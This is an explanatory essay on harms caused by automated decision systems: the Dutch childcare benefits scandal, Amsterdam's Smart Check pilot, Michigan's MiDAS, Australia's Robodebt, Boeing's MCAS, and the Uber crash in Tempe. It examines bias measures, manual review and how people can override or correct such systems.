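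When the model selected a family, the tax authority immediately suspended the family's payments. Officials asked the parents for more evidence of their entitlement but often refused to say what was missing or in doubt. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty describes families who fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, became ill or broke up. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, and the whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion.

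### The model's share of the harm

Accounts differ on how much of this to blame on the model. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm a "leading role" in the scandal. But in an earlier study of a welfare model in Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports wrote that it remained unclear how large a role the childcare model had played. Amnesty, which devoted a report to the model, calls it a small but important part of the affair.

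The harsh enforcement began in 2011, two years before the model. The tax authority's rules allowed it to reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the childcare costs. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. The rule treated the size of a debt as evidence of bad faith, and it hit poor families hardest because they had received the largest benefits and so owed the most. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim money even from parents it had wrongly accused.

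Officials also singled out people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The model helps to explain which families suffered, while the law and the recovery policy explain most of how badly they suffered. If officials had chosen families at random, the same rules would have been just as ruinous for each family selected, though fewer of those families would have been immigrants. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion to the error, a parent with a missing signature might only have had to sign the form.

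Replacing the model with hand-written rules would not have guaranteed fairness either. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple rule-based profile that the Dutch student finance agency used to check grants. The profile scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and contributed to indirect discrimination. Rule-based benefit systems in Michigan and Australia, which the next section covers, also led to false accusations.

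### Why manual review failed

An official reviewed each parent's file before the tax authority recorded the parent as a fraudster. This formally put a human in the loop, as legal limits on automated decisions are usually meant to ensure. However, the official could see only that the score was high and had no information about why.

If the official had been told that a parent had declared more childcare hours than the day-care centre had reported, a phone call to the centre might have settled the matter. Without a reason for the flag, the official had to search the whole file for something wrong. If an application has twenty entries and honest parents make an error in 2 percent of entries, about a third of honest applications contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An official who trusts the score will easily mistake that error for what the model detected. Even a diligent reviewer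 could do this, although automation bias is usually associated with reviewers who do not look closely enough.

The parents could often have cleared up the doubt if they had known what it was. The tax authority would not tell them, so the official had neither the model's reasons nor the family's answer to them. A workable review has to give both the official and the parent a reason specific enough to disprove. The parent also needs an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision, and payments have to continue during the appeal, because a family that has lost its home gains little from winning two years later.

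A right of appeal may do little to increase people's trust in such systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a long wait for a human decision, for example eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of a wrong rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. The surveys measured attitudes to a hypothetical appeal, so they do not show how many errors a real one would correct.

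### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to avoid all these mistakes. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a machine-learning system that would pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers were then doing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

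The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, such as the number of addresses an applicant has on file, showing how risk changes with that input. It adds up the values from these curves to produce a score, so an official can see how much each input contributed. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

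The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found in its technical analysis that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The result depended on how one measured bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

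| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the top three rows and against Dutch applicants in the bottom one. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. No imperfect model can make all such measures equal for both groups when the groups differ in this way, so the city had to choose. It chose to equalize the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

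By that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

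The city then corrected the model by *reweighting* the training data, making some examples count more than others. Among the cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and the label, making the model less likely to rely on inputs correlated with nationality. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The gap between men and women remained, while the gap in the false discovery rate and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants both grew.

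A live pilot followed in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government database. According to the entry, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third employee, from the income department, made the final decision. Staff received training against automation bias.

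The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was supposed to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

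The officials who reviewed Smart Check's flags were given the reasons for them, unlike the tax authority's officials. Reasons help a reviewer correct a bad flag, but they do not reduce the number of bad flags. In the end, a decision about the whole system, made while it was still a small trial, protected Amsterdam's applicants.

### Why the bias changed direction

Distribution shift explains part of what went wrong in the pilot. A model trained on cases where more than half warranted investigation will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants do, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. But a low threshold adds false positives in every group, and does not obviously explain why a bias against non-Dutch applicants became a bias against Dutch ones.

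The applicants may also have changed. The test used applications made during the pandemic, and people who applied for welfare in 2023 may have differed in ways that affected the model's results.

Chance could also account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. A share 22 percent higher among women would be 18.3 percent, so the model would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. The difference between the two shares would be 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the two that statisticians usually require before they dismiss chance. If the model wrongly flagged 25 percent of the men, the same relative gap would be 2.5 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. The sample therefore raised a concern about women but was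 perhaps too small to confirm it. The earlier finding about men is also subject to sampling error.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. Its size depended on the bias the city had measured in one set of applications, and part of that bias may have been due to chance. This could explain the reversal for nationality, but it is a poor explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city did not reweight by gender and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men in testing.

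The way flags were judged also changed between the test and the pilot. In the test, experts re-examined old applications, knowing their judgement would have no consequences. In the pilot, enforcement staff handled live cases. A false positive is a flag that a person later judges unnecessary, so a change in how people judge can look like a change in the model. The pilot produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch people, and the caseworkers' results showed the same pattern. Perhaps enforcement staff cleared these groups more often, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them.

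No single explanation fits everything, and a mixture of overcorrection, chance and changed judgements seems at least as likely as a change in the applicants. The city could have narrowed down the explanations by running both versions of the model on the pilot's applications and asking the same investigators to judge a random sample from both periods without seeing the scores. There would still have been some doubt about the data, because when the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its own division into training and test cases, and some results differed from its earlier report by more than rounding could explain.

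### The alternative to a model

Amsterdam ended the pilot and went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision, though people did not treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

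A flagging system that worked would spare many honest people an investigation and save money. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, and until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. Human suspicion can also be arbitrary. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won her case in court. Smart Check, Amsterdam's flagging system, would have repaid its cost in about three months if the city's projection had been right.

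But this defence holds only if the model selects people better than the alternatives do, and Rotterdam's was barely better. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a trained system to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of them a year. The model combined 500 *decision trees*, each a short series of questions about a person, with every tree correcting the errors of the trees before it. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. If that means it found 50 percent more frauds per investigation, it would find 15 frauds where the same number of random checks would find 10. The hypothetical model at the start of this section finds about fourteen times as many as random checks.

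Lighthouse Reports tested whether the Rotterdam model responded to sex by making two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and comparing the risk scores. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. The journalists could not check whether these groups also broke the rules more often, so the test does not show whether the model was more accurate for some groups than for others. Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to look for overrepresented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 and said that other internal checks had found bias it could not remove.

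Some critics would object even to an accurate model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, doubted that a government may judge citizens' future behaviour from data about the past. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, called Smart Check disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, with the error rates in the opening example, two in three flagged applicants would be honest. The council's argument is therefore strong if each flag leads to an intrusive investigation, but much weaker if it leads to a phone call about a missing form.

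### Card payments

Banks use machine-learning systems to flag suspicious card payments, and they can often correct a mistake within minutes. The system scores a payment's fraud risk while the customer waits, using details such as the amount, the place and the card's recent history. If the score is high, the bank can block the payment and send a message asking whether the customer made it. If the customer says yes, the bank lifts the block and the payment goes through on the second attempt.

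Here, the person who overrides the model is the one best placed to know the truth. The customer does not need to know the model's reasons, because they only have to say whether they made a single payment. The Dutch parents could not do this because nobody told them what question they had to answer.

Quick correction also lets the bank act on weaker evidence, by the same threshold rule as for email. Suppose an unnecessary confirmation message costs a customer €1 in annoyance and a missed fraud costs €200. The bank should then ask whenever the probability of fraud is above 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. If wrongly suspending a family's benefit does €5,000 of harm and missing a fraudulent claim costs the same amount, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Only 14 percent of the flags in the opening example were right, which is easily enough to justify asking someone a question but far too low to justify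 stopping their income.

Wrongly declined payments are harder to count than frauds. A customer who loses money to a thief will usually complain, but one whose genuine payment fails may use another card, and the bank may never learn that it made a mistake. If those payments enter the training data as frauds that the bank prevented, the model is trained on its own errors, much as the Dutch model could learn from officials' old suspicions. Banks can limit this by letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through and waiting to see which customers dispute, though they have to bear the losses from any fraud.

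Confirmation also fails some customers. A traveller whose phone has no signal cannot reply, and a thief who has stolen both the card and the phone can approve his own purchases. A customer tricked into making a payment may confirm it in good faith. When a bank freezes a whole account because it suspects the customer, asking that customer for a yes or no can hardly settle the matter. The customer may then be unable to pay the rent and, like the Dutch parents, needs a specific reason and someone with the power to reverse the decision before the rent is due.

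## Hand-written rules that caused harm

Writing a system's rules by hand instead of training it on data did not prevent serious harm in Michigan, in Australia or on the Boeing 737 MAX. Programmers had written every rule involved, and the software followed those rules. The results included tens of thousands of false fraud findings, A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts and two plane crashes that killed 346 people.

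### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The program compared claimants' records with what employers said they had paid, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. The agency called these rules "logic trees", and the judge remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

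Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Its rules treated people who did not reply as guilty, but many had simply stopped looking at the agency's messages. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, last received benefits in June 2013. Ten months later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. In May 2015 it demanded $34,475 from her: $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming, which was careless but hardly evidence of fraud.

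Another rule created some of the mismatches. When an employer did not itemise a claimant's pay by week, MiDAS divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks, according to another opinion in the same case from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would show earnings of $500 a week for all 13 weeks. The claimant would then appear to have hidden eight weeks of pay.

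The agency's staff could have overridden these findings. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. Even then, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to overrule it. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings by itself, usually at night. When staff did decide a case, they used the same logic trees, so they could repeat the program's mistake. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency then took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

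The state first reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review followed, which covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases that an investigator had also handled:

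| Who handled the original case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages come to about 44,000 reversed findings. Investigators appear to have prevented many errors, but the agency may have sent them cases with stronger evidence of fraud, which would make their contribution look larger than it was. An error rate of 44 percent is still very high for accusations of fraud.

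In most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often correctly detected an overpayment but misclassified it as fraud, which was the only finding that carried a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later refunded more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million for people MiDAS had falsely accused, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The class had about 3,000 members, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency's supervisors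 escaped personal liability because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia made a similar mistake with annual income. Its benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, up to a whole tax year. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided that total equally among the fortnights. If the average was higher than a recipient's reported income, the department presumed it had overpaid the recipient, who had to prove otherwise.

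Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A student with no income claims it from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
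|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$600 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | A$175 | A$0 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$425 | A$0 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but at A$425 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,525. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

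The calculation would have been right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that it suited students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In the example above, the debt would disappear if the employer had reported that the job began in January, but a start date would not help a casual worker whose shifts varied from one fortnight to the next.

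The department had compared its records with tax data for years. Officials used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies, contact the recipients and, if necessary, ask employers for exact dates. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview, explains how Robodebt removed most of the officials' work. The scheme was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies. Recipients had to account for pay from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

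In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people got in touch, so the department had reason to expect that it would use averaging by default in most cases. Some people who did reply confirmed that the annual total was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in another department, Social Services, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.

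Later attempts to stop the scheme also failed. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department kept using it for everyone else. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission referred neither official to prosecutors because key parts of its evidence were inadmissible in criminal courts.

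The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it were unlawful. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian prime minister's statement on the report's release (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission also criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other oversight bodies for failing to hinder the scheme.

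The government has cancelled the averaged debts and refunded what people paid. Victims received about A$112 million more in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages about A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants, although some will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

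### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its software but had only seconds to do so. The plane's new engines tended to push its nose up when its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

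MCAS followed a simple rule that moved the stabiliser if the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, without checking whether its reading was correct. These sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed attention.

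On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. That plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

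The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes two ways the pilots could override MCAS. They could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high. To stop it permanently, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, after which they had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

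Pilots could override the software by cutting power to the trim motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same plane. After the software had pushed the nose down several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. The plane landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew seem to have used the cutout switches too, but by then the plane was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The motor appears from the flight data to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

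Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the danger of such a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that the company had told the FAA.

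Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what makes a real failure confusing, because the testers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the sensor's bad readings also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

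Most of the pilots did not know MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. A few hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA eventually agreed.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The following June another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants at a meeting that month decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling plane. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

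The House committee blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on weak oversight by the FAA. The NTSB focused on the assumptions about pilots and recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of every alert a failure might trigger.

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the fault and instructed them to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The second plane crashed four months later, and Boeing then changed the software. Shepardson (2019) reported that the new version would compare both sensors and block MCAS if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The sensors had differed by 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so the check would have blocked MCAS on both without any pilot having to identify the problem.

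### What survives of the comparison

These cases show that software can cause harm even when people can read its rules. But they are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to judge whether hand-written or trained software does more harm overall. Many other hand-written programs calculate benefits or help to fly planes without incident.

Explicit rules also do not necessarily make mistakes less systematic. A caseworker who treats silence as a sign of guilt harms only the people whose cases they handle, but MiDAS applied the same assumption across a state. In this respect, its errors resembled the clustered mistakes of a trained system.

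Hand-written rules can also fail in conditions that their writers did not foresee. During the pandemic, the US government created new unemployment benefits with their own eligibility rules. MiDAS could detect fraud on these claims for only a few issues, such as undeclared pay or whether a person was available for work. It had no rule for someone who sent in false documents to qualify for the new benefits, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors. So MiDAS, which had earlier accused too many people, could not penalise some who might have been dishonest. But the agency could list exactly which issues the rules covered and which they missed, which nobody could do for a large neural network because its only specification is its examples.

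The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can find a fault by reading them, sometimes before anyone comes to harm. The Australian lawyers needed only a description of averaging to see that it might be unlawful. Boeing's engineer asked about the single sensor years before one failed in service. Yet the faulty rules stayed in use for a long time.

| Rule | In use | Duration | What happened just before it ended |
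|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fraud findings in MiDAS | October 2013 to August 2015 | 22 months | Problems arose with parts of the system |
| Averaging in Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | 52 months | The Solicitor-General gave adverse legal advice |
| MCAS with a single sensor | May 2017 to March 2019 | 22 months | A second plane crashed |

Most of the delay usually came after someone had found the fault. In Australia, people who knew about it hid it from those who could have stopped the scheme. At Boeing, engineers raised the problem, but colleagues dismissed their concerns. Most of the people at risk had no way to read the rules. Michigan did not warn claimants in its new questionnaire that failing to reply would count as fraud.

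The advantage was more useful for repairs. Boeing's engineers could add a comparison between two sensors and predict what it would do. The Australian government could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them. Amsterdam, by contrast, adjusted its trained welfare model to remove one bias and then found the opposite bias in the pilot, for reasons that remain uncertain.

Whether a trained system would have done better depends on the case. In Michigan, a model trained on properly investigated claims would probably have treated an unanswered questionnaire as weak evidence of fraud, but the same investigations would also have exposed the fault in the hand-written rule. If the agency had trained a model on MiDAS's own findings, in which every unanswered questionnaire was labelled "fraud", the model would have learned the same bad rule in a form that was harder to see.

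A trained system might well have made fewer errors than Robodebt's flat averaging. It could have learned, for instance, that students' pay often changes when a course ends, and so estimated fortnightly income more accurately. But its figures would still have been estimates, and the law required actual income. Recipients might also have found them harder to challenge than the results of simple division, which anyone with payslips and a calculator could check.

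A trained controller would probably have been a poor replacement for MCAS. If it had been trained on flights with working sensors, the Ethiopian plane's reading of 74.5 degrees would have been unlike anything in its training data, and engineers could not have been confident about how it would respond. Engineers who thought of sensor faults could have included them in the training data, but a hand-written comparison of the two sensors would have been simpler and easier to verify. Aircraft engineers who use trained controllers often pair them with simpler backup controllers for this reason.

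## Cars with a supervising driver

Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take over at once. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, a supervising driver may have only seconds to override the software, often after watching the car drive well for months.

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to handle. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems. Uber was aiming for Level 4 with its test cars, but they were not ready to drive unsupervised, so it employed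 operators to supervise from behind the wheel, much as a Level 2 driver does.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. It was traveling at about 44 mph when it detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her. The table uses the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

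| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path the software predicted | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | None yet | None | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | – |
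| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | A one-second pause in braking begins |
| 1.0 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
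| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator turns the wheel |

The software used an object's earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also had no rule to account for pedestrians who might want to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

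Unstable labels are an expected mistake for a trained classifier, but discarding the positions was a design decision that a reviewer could have questioned, as was the use of a single sensor in MCAS. The situation was also not unusual. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-road, and Uber trained them for it.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and paused braking. Uber had added the pause because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it started. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow gently.

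Removing the pause alone would have changed little, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. The speed lost after t seconds is ½ × 5 × t², which over 1.2 seconds comes to 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. The car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Before the pause began, the software had already lost more than four seconds to changing its label for her.

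The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left the Volvo system on.

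### The operator and her employer

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. To stop in time, Vasquez had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the curve. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show, as it had throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the driving time looking there, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no activity.

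Even a careful operator might have lost some of those seconds. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so they had to give the car a chance to react first. From the driver's seat, they could not easily tell whether it would brake late or not at all.

Uber had made lapses of attention more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. It filmed every operator but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Those checks still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. The division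 had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in that job.

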